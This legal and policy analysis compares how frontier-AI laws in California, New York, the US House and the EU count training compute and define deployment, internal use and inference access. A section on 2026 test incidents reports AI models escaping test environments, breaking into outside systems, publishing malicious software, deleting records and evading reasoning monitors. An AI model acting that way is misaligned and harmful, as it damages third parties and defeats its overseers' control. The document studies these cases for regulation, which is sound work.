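California's threshold applies to foundation models, which developers train on broad data and people can adapt to many tasks. In the text that AGORA reproduces, a foundation model meets the threshold if its training takes more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model that it intends to train past the threshold, so it knows from the first day that the act covers it.

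The New York State Senate's bill text has the same threshold and counting rule, which New York adopted only in the March 2026 amendment. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the first version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing. It also covered smaller models that a developer made by distilling one of those. The amendment removed both the cost test and the distillation rule, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

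The U.S. House of Representatives bill has the same counting rule except for its catch-all term, "substantial modification", which it defines elsewhere as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, such as adding a feature or releasing a weight. Those changes may take almost no computation, while a new training method that is neither fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning could use 10^25 operations without changing how anyone deploys the model. Read literally, the catch-all therefore adds almost nothing to the count. Congress could still fix this. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Rep. Suhas Subramanyam was pushing in August for a September committee vote and for new language on containing models. By mid-September the House had not taken up any of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer, according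 to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

The EU's AI Act instead uses a lower threshold to create a presumption. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

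The detailed counting rules are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Providers should generally count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. That includes generating private synthetic data, meaning training material that a model writes, and it includes the part the developer throws away. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count all 100. Providers may leave out:

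- safety tests and other evaluations
- experiments that only teach the staff something
- the training of a separate model that grades answers during reinforcement learning
- the training of the large model behind a distilled one
- synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- activations that the software calculates a second time to save memory.

The guidelines do not bind providers or judges, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

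The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 to deal with problems such as missing technical standards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Separately, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The threshold does not appear to have changed since.

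### One model, five totals

Suppose the developer in the running example used 7 × 10^25 operations for pretraining, 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, 1.5 × 10^25 to generate private synthetic data, and 1 × 10^25 on a run that it abandoned. The American threshold is 10^26, or 10 × 10^25.

| What the count includes | Total operations | Frontier model in California and New York? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7 × 10^25 | No |
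| Pretraining and reinforcement learning | 9 × 10^25 | No |
| Those two and the abandoned run | 10 × 10^25 | No, by a single operation |
| Those two and the synthetic data | 10.5 × 10^25 | Yes |
| All four | 11.5 × 10^25 | Yes |

The third row falls outside because the model must take *more than* 10^26 operations. California and New York clearly count the first two items, so this model's status depends on the synthetic data and the abandoned run, which neither law mentions. Both laws provide that the total "shall include" the listed items, and a regulator could argue that this wording allows others. The developer could answer that generating text is inference, and that running one model does not train another.

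That answer makes the definition easy to evade, because reinforcement learning also involves generating text. Suppose a model writes a million practice answers and the developer uses the best of them to change its weights. If the software does this in a continuous loop, the process is reinforcement learning, which the laws explicitly count. If the software instead saves the best answers to a file and a fine-tuning job reads the file a week later, the fine-tuning counts but generating the million answers arguably doesn't, even though the chips do nearly the same work in both cases.

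The European rule treats both versions alike as long as the data stays private, but a developer that published its synthetic data could leave out the 1.5 × 10^25 operations. The European Commission made this exception because providers may be unable to tell public synthetic data from other public text. That is a poor reason to exempt data the developer generated itself, though it is a good one for data generated by others.

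The treatment of the abandoned run should depend on what the developer kept. If the developer learned only that a setting does not work and restarted from random weights, no operation from the old run is part of the final model, and the European rule excludes it. If the developer reloaded a checkpoint and continued, the operations up to that checkpoint helped produce the final weights, and the guidelines count the training behind any weights that a developer builds into a new model. The American phrase "original training run" could refer to either run.

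Whether developers store or recalculate activations could matter even more. Calculating the gradients requires the activations from earlier in the same step, but storing them takes so much memory that developers often discard most of them and calculate them again. In a typical step, producing the activations takes about a third of the operations. Recalculating all of them would leave the weights unchanged but raise the pretraining figure from 7 × 10^25 to about 9.3 × 10^25. With reinforcement learning, the total would be about 11.3 × 10^25, and the model would pass the American threshold without any synthetic data.

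The two estimation methods in the European guidelines treat this differently. The first multiplies what the chips could have done by how hard they worked:

C = N · L · H · U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed and U the share of that speed the developer actually used. This counts everything the chips did, including recalculated activations, unless the provider subtracts them. The second method, for large language models of a standard design, uses the number of weights P and the number of tokens D in the training data:

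C ≈ 6 · P · D

For a model with a trillion weights, 7 × 10^25 operations correspond to about 12 trillion tokens. This formula ignores recalculation. The guidelines let providers choose either method as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. The true figure behind a reported 9 × 10^25 could therefore be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^25 to 11.7 × 10^25. This uncertainty hardly matters in Europe for this model, which passes the 10^25 threshold after a seventh of its pretraining. Under the American laws, which specify neither a method nor a margin, it could determine whether the developer has any duties.

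### When two companies train the same model

The dental practice that fine-tuned a frontier model on its appointment messages now has a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The practice itself might have used 2 × 10^17 of those operations, about two billionths of the threshold. In California and New York, it can point to the definition of a frontier developer, which requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. The natural reading is that only the person's own computing counts.

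The same reading leaves a gap for larger companies. Suppose one company pretrains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and sells it to an unrelated company, which adds 5 × 10^25. The finished model took 11 × 10^25 operations, so it is a frontier model, but neither company is a frontier developer because neither used more than 10^26. A court could close the gap by counting the first company's run toward the second's total, since the counting rule includes "the original training run" without specifying whose. But then the dental practice would be a frontier developer too. The practice's defence is weaker under the House bill, which omits the words about what the person has used or intends to use.

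The European guidelines avoid this dilemma with a relative test. A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines treat using more than a third of the original training compute as a sign of such a change. The second company above used five-sixths, so it would be a provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens only in exceptional circumstances. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original compute, and the model poses systemic risk, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 operations. For a model trained with 10.5 × 10^25 operations, the original developer's secrecy would lower the threshold from 3.5 × 10^25 to about 3.3 × 10^24.

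A new provider's duties cover only its modification, although a provider of a model with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk. Under the guidelines, it also matters who controls the weights when a customer fine-tunes a model on the developer's servers. This is close to the control rule that the torrent-site case suggested.

The one-third test has no rule for adding up successive modifications. If four unrelated companies in turn each added 30% to the training compute of the model they received, the total would nearly triple (1.3^4 ≈ 2.86), but none of them would exceed the one-third threshold. The Commission could still find that one of them had changed the model significantly, since the threshold is only indicative.

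### Gradients and checkpoints

A compute threshold counts an operation however quickly the software discards its result, so the gradients and activations inside a training run do not raise the problem that copyright courts had with data that lasted for a second. Cablevision avoided making copies by overwriting its buffers, but a developer cannot reduce its compute total by overwriting the weights faster.

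Checkpoints are harder, because each one is a complete and usable model. On a cluster that performs 10^20 useful operations a second, a checkpoint saved at 9.95 × 10^25 operations and another saved at 10.05 × 10^25 are less than three hours apart. They would behave almost identically, but only the second is a frontier model. If the company had planned the longer run, California would already treat it as a frontier developer. But the transparency report is due only when a company deploys a frontier model, so the company could release the earlier checkpoint without publishing a report.

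The European guidelines avoid this by treating everything the same provider develops from one large pretraining run as a single model. According to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the Commission's earlier working paper would have let a developer's own modifications create a new model. The final rule is harder to evade, and developers don't have to prepare separate documentation for every version.

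### Models that learn while people use them

A model can learn during a conversation without any change to its weights. Engineers call this in-context learning. If a customer pastes in a manual for an unfamiliar machine, the model can answer questions about the machine because the text is part of its input. This is not training under any of the definitions, because the manual affects only the key-value cache, not the weights.

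Test-time training produces a similar effect by changing the weights. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal et al., 2025) describes one version. As the model reads a long document, it repeatedly predicts the next token, measures its errors and adjusts its weights, using the same step as ordinary training. The weights come to hold a compressed version of the text, so the model can work with long documents without keeping all of the earlier text available. A service that used this method could restore the original weights after each session, so that the next customer received an unchanged model.

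If every change to the weights counted as training, a lawyer who uploaded a contract would start a training run. Under the European formula, a model with a trillion weights would need about 6 × 10^17 operations to learn from a document of 100,000 tokens. The example's model, with 9 × 10^25 operations from pretraining and reinforcement learning, is 1 × 10^25 short of the American threshold and would reach it after about 17 million such documents. If customers uploaded ten million a day, the model would become a frontier model on the second day after its release, even though the service had discarded every change. A court might avoid this result by holding that the customers, not the developer, had made the changes.

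European law is also unclear on this point. The AI Act's preamble describes the cumulative total as covering work that enhances a model "prior to deployment", which would leave out changes made during sessions. But under the guidelines, providers should track training compute throughout the model's lifecycle and count all computation that directly contributes to updating the weights.

In continual learning, updates to a model's weights carry over to later tasks. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) describes a system in which a model reads new information, writes its own training notes about it and then fine-tunes itself on the notes. The researchers found that the model gradually did worse on earlier material as these updates accumulated.

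A model that learns this way has no final version. California requires a transparency report for a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. If the weights change slightly every night, each change may be too small to count as substantial, yet after a year the model could be very different from the one in the report. Comparing each night's model with the last one reported would solve this, because the small changes would add up. The European approach does not depend on versions, because it requires providers to keep documentation up to date and assess risk continuously.

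### Does the change persist?

Test-time training and continual learning change the weights in the same way. What separates them is whether the change survives, so a legislature could build its definition on that:

> Training is computation that sets or changes a model's weights, if the change outlasts the session or task that produced it.

A judge would have to measure how long a change to the weights lasts, rather than how long each version of them does. In an ordinary run, each version lasts a few seconds before the next one overwrites it. If a court timed each version separately, as the Second Circuit timed each piece of data in Cablevision's buffers, no step would count as persistent and no ordinary run would count as training. But a change made in one step carries into every later version, much as the pattern of Judge Linn's fountain survives while the water changes.

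This definition excludes the lawyer's contract and includes continual learning. It also sensibly handles abandoned runs, whose changes reach the final model only if the developer reloads a checkpoint.

Its weakness is that a developer can keep repeating the same temporary change. Suppose the developer uses 1 × 10^25 operations to teach its model advanced hacking and stores the result as an add-on file, which its software loads at the start of every session and removes at the end. The developer could argue that the model's own weights always return to their original state and that no change outlasts a session, even though every customer would be using the improved model. For smaller changes, the developer would not even need to keep a file, since it could repeat a few training steps at each login. It could not do that with the hacking add-on, because 10^25 operations would keep the example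 cluster busy for 28 hours each time.

An aggregation rule can repair this:

> A change also counts if the developer, or anyone acting for it, applies the same or an equivalent change in more than one session. Each change counts once, and only towards the model that carries it.

The last sentence keeps the rule from being overbroad. A service might save a small personal add-on for each of a billion users, but each user's model carries only one, so together they do not amount to a frontier model. Similarly, if a thousand lawyers upload the same statute, the resulting changes do not count, because the lawyers, not the developer, chose the text.

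| What happens | Any weight change | Persistent changes only | Persistence with aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A step inside an ordinary training run | Training | Training | Training |
| Learning from text in the conversation | Not training | Not training | Not training |
| Test-time training on a customer's document, then a reset | Training | Not training | Not training |
| The developer's add-on, loaded anew for each session | Training | Arguably not | Training |
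| The same small update, repeated at each login | Training | Not training | Training, counted once |
| Continual learning | Training | Training | Training |

Two difficulties remain. "Equivalent" is functional wording, so if a developer varied its update slightly for each session, neither it nor the regulator could be sure how a court would treat the update. The developer could also store what it wants the model to know as plain text and add that text to every conversation. No definition of training can cover this, because the weights don't change. The House bill's definition of "substantial modification" may cover it, because adding a new feature to a deployed model can require a new transparency report even if the weights stay the same.

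### Merged and distilled models

Developers can combine two models by averaging their weights. For models with a trillion weights each, this takes a few trillion operations, a negligible amount compared with training. Suppose a company trains two models separately with 6 × 10^25 operations each and then merges them. The European guidelines add the two runs together, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26. California's rule refers to "the original training run", in the singular, so the company could argue that each model is below the threshold and that the merger added almost no compute.

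In practice, merging models usually works well only if they were trained from the same earlier model. A company might therefore use 4 × 10^25 operations on a common first stage and then 3.5 × 10^25 on each of two branches. The correct total is 11 × 10^25, because the first stage happened only once. A rule that added each branch's full history would count that stage twice and give 15 × 10^25.

Distilled models are the opposite case, because the count may leave out most of the computation behind them. If a developer trains a small model with 2 × 10^25 operations on answers from its large one, the small model falls well below the American threshold, however capable it is. The EU also leaves out the large model's training, although this small model would still pass the European threshold. A developer could therefore keep its most expensive model to itself and sell only the distilled version.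 In California, it would still be a frontier developer because of the large model, but it would not have to publish a transparency report for the model its customers use.

New York's original rule would have covered that product. As A&O Shearman describes it, the rule applied to a smaller model with capabilities similar to the larger one's, which is much narrower than covering every model that learned from a chatbot's answers. It still could have covered an outside company that had no way of knowing how much computing went into the model it imitated. Legislatures could restore the rule only where the same company or its affiliates trained both models, since that company knows how much computing went into each and can compare them.

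### Objections to counting operations

Rules for counting operations matter less if operations are a poor measure of risk. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between computing power and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Developers find ways to get more from the same number of operations, and smaller models often outperform larger, older ones. Computation after training also improves results, as *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* warned. On this view, a fixed threshold will over time miss dangerous models trained with fewer operations and cover ordinary models as training runs grow.

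Bertuzzi's prediction that tens of models will pass 10^25 illustrates the second failure. The first is harder to demonstrate, but as the compute needed for a given capability falls, more companies can reach it below the threshold.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is currently the best measure for identifying models that may deserve attention, partly because developers can estimate it before training and outsiders can check it. They support using compute thresholds as a first filter, but think regulators should use other evidence to decide what a developer must do about a model's risks. The European Commission likewise calls training compute an imperfect proxy, but values having a single number that reflects both a model's size and the amount of its training data.

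This defence fits European law better than American law. A provider in the EU can avoid classification by presenting test results to show that its model is not among the most advanced, although it carries the burden of proof and cannot rely on its safety measures. The Commission can also designate a capable model that took fewer than 10^25 operations to train. In California and New York, and under the House bill, the compute threshold is a strict cutoff, so a developer just above it cannot avoid coverage by showing that its model is harmless, and officials cannot extend coverage to a dangerous model just below it. California and New York soften this for smaller companies by reserving the heaviest duties for large frontier developers.

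Replacing the compute threshold with a test of capabilities would remove most of the counting disputes, because it would no longer matter whether an abandoned run or a recalculated activation belonged in the total. But a developer cannot test a model that does not exist yet, and somebody would have to choose the tests and keep them current. The best argument for counting is that a company can know before it starts training whether the law will apply, but under the current American wording, the company in the worked example would not know even after it had finished.

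## Defining deployment and internal use

In California, the due date of a developer's transparency report depends on the definition of "deploy." Under the codified act, as reproduced by the legal research site Counsel Stack, a developer deploys a frontier model by making it "available to a third party" to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. The definition excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model.

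### California's definition, phrase by phrase

**Making the model available.** Only the developer's own act counts, and nobody outside has to use the model. If a chatbot goes live at 3 a.m. and its first visitor arrives at 6 a.m., the developer deployed it at 3 a.m. The definition sets no minimum duration or number of users. If a thief copies the weights, the developer has not made the model available. A mistake is harder to classify. If a badly configured server leaves the weights open to the public for a weekend, the developer has literally made them available, but a court that wanted some element of volition, as Judge Whyte did in *Netcom*, might not call that deployment.

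None of the American texts defines "a third party," so it is unclear whether the cloud host in the running example is one. The host is a separate company, and the developer gives it a complete working copy of the weights.

If putting a model on a host's computers were enough for deployment, the definition would cover companies with no customers for the model. The exception for developing a model covers a company that trains on rented computers, but perhaps not one whose staff later use the finished model on the same computers to write software or check invoices. It makes more sense to read "use" and "copying" as things the third party may do for its own purposes. The host runs the model only on the developer's instructions, so deployment would begin when the French customer can type a question.

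The words "use, modification, copying or combination" cover published weights, and "use" is broad enough to cover a chatbot whose customers never receive the weights. They do not clearly cover someone who receives only the model's output. For example, a developer could open a translation agency where customers email their documents, an employee pastes them into an unreleased model, and the employee emails back the results. The customers would get much the same service as from a chatbot, but the developer could say that only its employee used the model. A court that reasoned as the Supreme Court did in *Aereo* might disregard the employee's role.

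**Developing or evaluating.** The exception does not specify whose purpose counts. When a customer asks the model for a recipe, the customer wants the recipe, but the developer may want to evaluate how well the model writes it. The word "primary" implies that access can have several purposes, so a court would have to rank them.

New York's act uses the same definition and exception. The U.S. House of Representatives bill adds that the developer must make the model available "in interstate or foreign commerce", a condition that any online service meets. But the bill also defines a foundation model as one "made available or used" in such commerce. A newly trained model that nobody has used yet might therefore not count as a frontier model, and the theft of its weights might not be a reportable incident. Courts usually read "commerce" broadly, so this gap may be small.

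If security or national security reasons require a confidential release, the House bill also lets a developer delay publishing its transparency report until it deploys the model more widely. The developer must still send the report to the Under Secretary of Commerce by the time of the confidential release. California lets developers redact a published report but has no similar delay.

### The European terms

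The EU's AI Act does not use "deploy" in this sense. Its duties for general-purpose models depend on "placing on the market", which means making a model available on the EU market for the first time. Making available means supplying the model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. "Putting into service" means supplying an AI system for first use, to a customer or for the provider's own use. This term applies to systems, such as a finished chatbot, and not to models alone, so it does not directly cover a developer whose staff use a model that the company has never sold.

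The Act's preamble partly fills that gap. A provider that builds its own model into a system it sells or puts into service has placed the model on the market, unless it uses the model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models also list internal use that is essential to providing a product or service to third parties as an example of placing on the market. The translation agency would therefore probably be covered in Europe, even though its customers never use the model directly.

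The Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, except testing in real-world conditions. It has no exception for evaluators worded like California's.

### Five kinds of limited release

A developer that releases a model at noon and withdraws it at one has deployed it under every American text and placed it on the market in Europe, because none of these texts sets a minimum duration. This is sensible for published weights, since someone with a ten-gigabit connection could download the running example's one-terabyte model four times in that hour and keep the copies after the withdrawal.

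The penalty for a missing report may depend on how long the violation lasts, however. According to Goodwin, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and only from large frontier developers. The House bill would count each day of a continuing violation separately, but it is unclear whether a developer could end the violation by withdrawing the model or would have to publish the report.

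Withdrawn models can also return. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reported that Anthropic suspended both models for all customers because it could not check nationality in real time. Access returned on July 1, after the department lifted its controls. An unchanged model that returns after 19 days or less is neither new nor substantially modified, so California would not require a second report. In Europe, it was already on the market.

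Giving one third party access to a model is enough for deployment. A trial for 1% of a chatbot's 200 million users reaches two million people, so it meets the definition. The developer could still invoke the evaluation exception, because software companies do run such trials to measure how a new version performs. But the users are relying on the answers for their own work. If the developer's interest in the results were enough, the exception would cover nearly every release, since developers constantly study how customers use their models. It would also cover a year-long "trial" that included half of a developer's users.

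The exception seems designed for outside testers. Without it, a developer would have to publish its transparency report before giving them access, even though a large developer's report must describe how far outside evaluators took part. The exception depends only on purpose, so it covers testers even if their precautions are poor.

Suppose a developer belongs to a group that also owns a supermarket chain, and 50,000 of the chain's employees start using the developer's unreleased model. California's act defines an affiliate as a person that controls, is controlled by, or shares common control with another, and it adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's. The chain could argue that a group treated as one company for revenue should also be treated as one for deployment. A regulator could answer that the legislature named affiliates where it wanted to include them and did not name them in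 the definition of deployment. The chain's argument is somewhat stronger under New York's act, because the New York State Senate text defines a "person" to include a group "acting in concert", and a group that is a single person has no third parties inside it.

Treating a subsidiary as a third party would also cause trouble. A developer whose research team works for a British subsidiary would be making its model available to a third party whenever the team used it. The exception for development would cover the researchers' use, but not use by the subsidiary's other staff, such as accountants.

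The House bill's definition of an affiliate has a separate flaw because it requires control "through an intermediary". Read literally, the definition excludes a subsidiary the developer owns directly, so that subsidiary's revenue and AI spending would not count towards the bill's thresholds. California avoids this by including direct control.

Suppose a bank pays $2 million a year for early access to a model. The contract calls the bank an evaluation partner and requires a monthly feedback form, but the bank mostly uses the model to answer its customers. Payment does not show whether the bank is a tester or a customer, since testers may pay for usage and customers may get free trials. The words "primary purpose" let a court look beyond the contract, for example at what share of the bank's requests were tests. In Europe, the bank's commercial use would probably mean that the developer had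 placed the model on the market.

| Case | California, New York and the House bill | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Release withdrawn after an hour | Deployed | Placed on the market |
| Trial for 1% of users | Deployed, unless a court accepts that the trial mainly evaluates the model | Placed on the market |
| Outside safety testers | Not deployed | Probably not placed on the market |
| An affiliate's staff | Unclear | Depends on whether the use is essential to a service for outsiders or affects people's rights |
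| Paying customer called an evaluator | Deployed if its own business is the primary purpose | Probably placed on the market |

### Internal use

California and New York do not require a transparency report for a model that a developer uses only internally, even for months. However, large frontier developers must describe in their safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight mechanisms. They must also describe how they review their safeguards before deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Neither act defines "extensively", so a developer could argue that daily use by 200 engineers does not qualify.

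California dropped a proposal to make developers publish risk assessments of internally used models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written shortly before the bill passed, lists this change among the amendments that addressed opponents' concerns. Large developers now send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Because they must summarize "any assessment", how much the state learns depends heavily on how often and how thoroughly each developer's own framework requires it to assess risks.

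The House bill drops the word "extensively", so a large developer would have to explain how it decides whether to use a model internally, however limited the use. But the bill also drops the separate requirement to describe how the developer manages the risks of internal use. Developers in the bill's highest tier would need a licensed outside organisation to assess those risks and report at least every six months.

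One clause of the House bill refers to "internally deployed models", which cannot exist under the bill's definition of "deploy". A court would probably read the term as another name for internal use. A regulator could instead cite the phrase as evidence that deployment doesn't always require a third party.

Researchers had already identified internal use as a gap. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research argue that companies may use their best models to speed up their own AI research with little outside scrutiny. They worry that developers could lose control of such models, or that one company could gain great power before outsiders noticed. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), by Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper, examines American and European rules and finds that their unclear scope may let internal systems escape regulation. It also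 criticises one-time checks, because internal systems keep changing.

These were mostly arguments about what could happen, but in the summer of 2026 developers disclosed several cases in which models had already affected outsiders during tests.

### The 2026 test incidents

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had left an isolated environment during an internal cybersecurity test. According to TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* (2026), the models reached production systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and service credentials, but no sign of changes to its public models.

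Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. In September, Anthropic described a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In all four, the company had given the model a hacking exercise in a fictional setting and told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left it online.

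The consequences differed:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then entered a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target because the names were similar, downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, broke into outside accounts but stopped when it realised they were real. In most reruns from earlier points in the same test, it carried on.
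- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that the models had tried to hide what they had done. It reported that they were running without the cybersecurity safeguards used on its released products, and that one product's safeguards would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. An internal version of a model can therefore be more dangerous to outsiders than the released version.

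The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another incident on August 4. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and that it took unauthorised actions online. In this case a third party was using the model, but for evaluation.

### Did any statutory term cover them?

The developers had not deployed the models to the organisations whose systems the models entered, because nobody had offered those organisations a model to use. Giving a model to the test partner or to the British testers would fall within the evaluation exception. The test runs therefore did not require a transparency report in California, the only one of the two states whose act was in force at the time.

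California separately requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, whether or not they have deployed the model (Counsel Stack reproduces this section too). But loss of control and unauthorised access to weights count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The legislature narrowed some of these categories to actual harm in the same round of amendments that made the internal assessments confidential. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but nothing in Anthropic's account comes near that scale.

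The remaining category covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, and these would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's claims to be in a simulation. A regulator could call that deception, but Anthropic found no evidence that the models were trying to evade oversight, and the wording seems to require a technique aimed at the developer. The incidents probably did not have to be reported in California, and New York's identical categories would lead to the same result.

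The House bill comes closest, because it counts "loss of control" without requiring an injury. That term fits OpenAI's models, which got out of an isolated environment. It fits Anthropic's less well, since they kept working on their assigned exercises and the way out was already open. The bill does not define control, so a developer could argue that it never lost control because it could have switched the model off at any time. In the European Union, running these tests did not place a model on the market. A test version of a model already on sale is a closer case, because the Commission might treat the two versions as the same model.

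The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, would probably not have covered the tests either. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down a system after certain incidents, but not those that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing". It requires red-teaming to take place in a controlled environment, so a regulator could argue that a test connected to the open internet does not qualify. But it sets no such condition for "other structured testing".

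Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, said that an incident like OpenAI's "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Suhas Subramanyam, the co-sponsor who wants to add containment language, said in August that the current text only assumes developers will contain their models (Defense One, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

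### Persons, effects or time

If deployment is defined by availability to persons, a developer knows in advance whether the definition applies. Developers have a strong case for this definition when the duty is to publish something before a release. A company may create hundreds of internal versions of a model, and a public report on each would reveal its plans to competitors while giving the public little information about any product. Counting tests as deployment would also give companies a reason to test less or to exclude outside testers. These arguments support a clear trigger for the transparency report, but they do not show that a model has no effect on people before its release.

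Basing a duty on effects outside the developer would cover the 2026 incidents. But effects come too late to trigger a report due before release, and almost every useful model has some. Even an internal model has outside effects if it emails a supplier. Finding effects also takes extensive searching. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the Opus 4.6 incident, which happened in January and came to light in August. Its wider search covered about 481 million transcripts, of which 9.2 million needed a second review. If a deadline runs from discovery, a developer that never searches gets more time than one that does, so an effects rule needs a duty to keep logs and search them.

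Duration is the worst criterion for defining deployment or internal use. Each of Anthropic's seven test runs involved between roughly 10 and 34 hours of active work. Even at 34 hours each, the runs would total 238 hours, or about ten days, so a rule exempting internal use of less than 30 days would have exempted all of them. For releases, a minimum duration would exempt a developer that published weights for an hour, even though people could keep their copies forever. Duration could still help define "extensively" if a legislature wanted to spare developers a full risk assessment for a version that staff try for an afternoon without internet access.

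Since availability suits reports before release and effects suit reports of incidents, a statute could use a separate rule for each:

A developer deploys a frontier model when it lets anyone outside the developer use, copy or modify the model, or when it sells a service that consists mainly of the model's answers. Affiliates that help develop the model do not count as outside the developer. Giving someone access to test or develop the model is not deployment unless they also use it for their own business, and neither is having someone store or run it only on the developer's instructions.

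> A developer must report any case where a frontier model that it or its tester is running enters or changes a computer system without the owner's permission, whether or not the developer has deployed the model.

The deployment rule covers the translation agency, the bank, the supermarket employees and the 1% trial, but not the cloud host or a British research subsidiary. A developer would have to publish a report before even a small public trial. For companies below the $500 million revenue threshold, California's report requires little more than contact details, a release date, supported languages and formats, and intended uses and restrictions, so the burden seems modest. The word "mainly" would still be open to dispute. For example, a law firm might or might not be selling the model's answers if it uses its own frontier model to draft advice that its lawyers then check and rewrite.

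The incident rule covers only runs by the developer or its testers, because criminals also use released models to break into systems and a developer cannot report attacks it does not know about. It excludes authorised security tests because the system's owner has agreed to them. The rule would still produce some trivial reports, such as when a model tries a default password on a forgotten server. A regulator might allow developers to submit those together once a quarter.

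The rule also does not depend on what the model believed. In July, Anthropic reported that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of the simulation. By September, after rerunning parts of the tests and examining the models' internal activity, it considered that claim too strong. That work could not have been finished within a legal deadline of 72 hours, or even 15 days, but the affected companies' records could show within hours that somebody had entered their systems.

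## Defining inference access

The French customer in the running example uses the model without receiving it. The California and New York laws address this customer only through the word "deploy", and neither has a term for the access the customer gets.

A legislature might also want to regulate who can query a model, because a model that finds security holes is useful to any criminal who can query it, whoever holds the weights. Such a law would need a definition of inference access, and the nearest existing attempts come from US export control.

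### What a remote user receives

Inference access comes in several degrees, and at each of them the provider keeps the weights.

| Degree of access | What the user receives |
|---|---|
| Chat in the provider's own app | Answers, subject to the provider's instructions and filters |
| Requests from the user's own software | Answers to the user's own instructions, possibly thousands an hour |
| Probabilities | A figure for how likely the model considered each token, and the leading alternatives |
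| Fine-tuning on the provider's machines | Answers from a model whose behaviour the user has changed |
| A version without safeguards, usually for outside testers | Answers that the provider normally blocks |

Someone who rents chips and loads their own model onto them has something different, namely computing power, and they hold the weights as well.

The probabilities a model returns can reveal a small part of its weights. In its last step, a model multiplies a few thousand numbers by a grid of weights to get a score for each of perhaps 100,000 possible tokens. Because the grid stays the same, every list of scores follows the same pattern, and someone who collects enough lists can work out the grid. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20 to recover the grids of two small OpenAI models in a mathematically equivalent form.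 OpenAI and Google then changed what their services return. The grid was a tiny part of each model, but a law that assumes remote users receive no weights is slightly wrong.

### What the host keeps for a session

For every token it processes, each layer of the model calculates two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, which it consults when it processes later tokens. These lists make up the key-value cache. Its size in bytes is

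M = 2 · L · d · b · T

where L is the number of layers, d the number of values in each list, b the bytes per value and T the number of tokens so far. With 80 layers, lists of 1,024 values and two bytes per value, each token takes up about 330 kilobytes. A conversation of 10,000 tokens then needs 3.3 gigabytes, although its text would fit in about 40 kilobytes.

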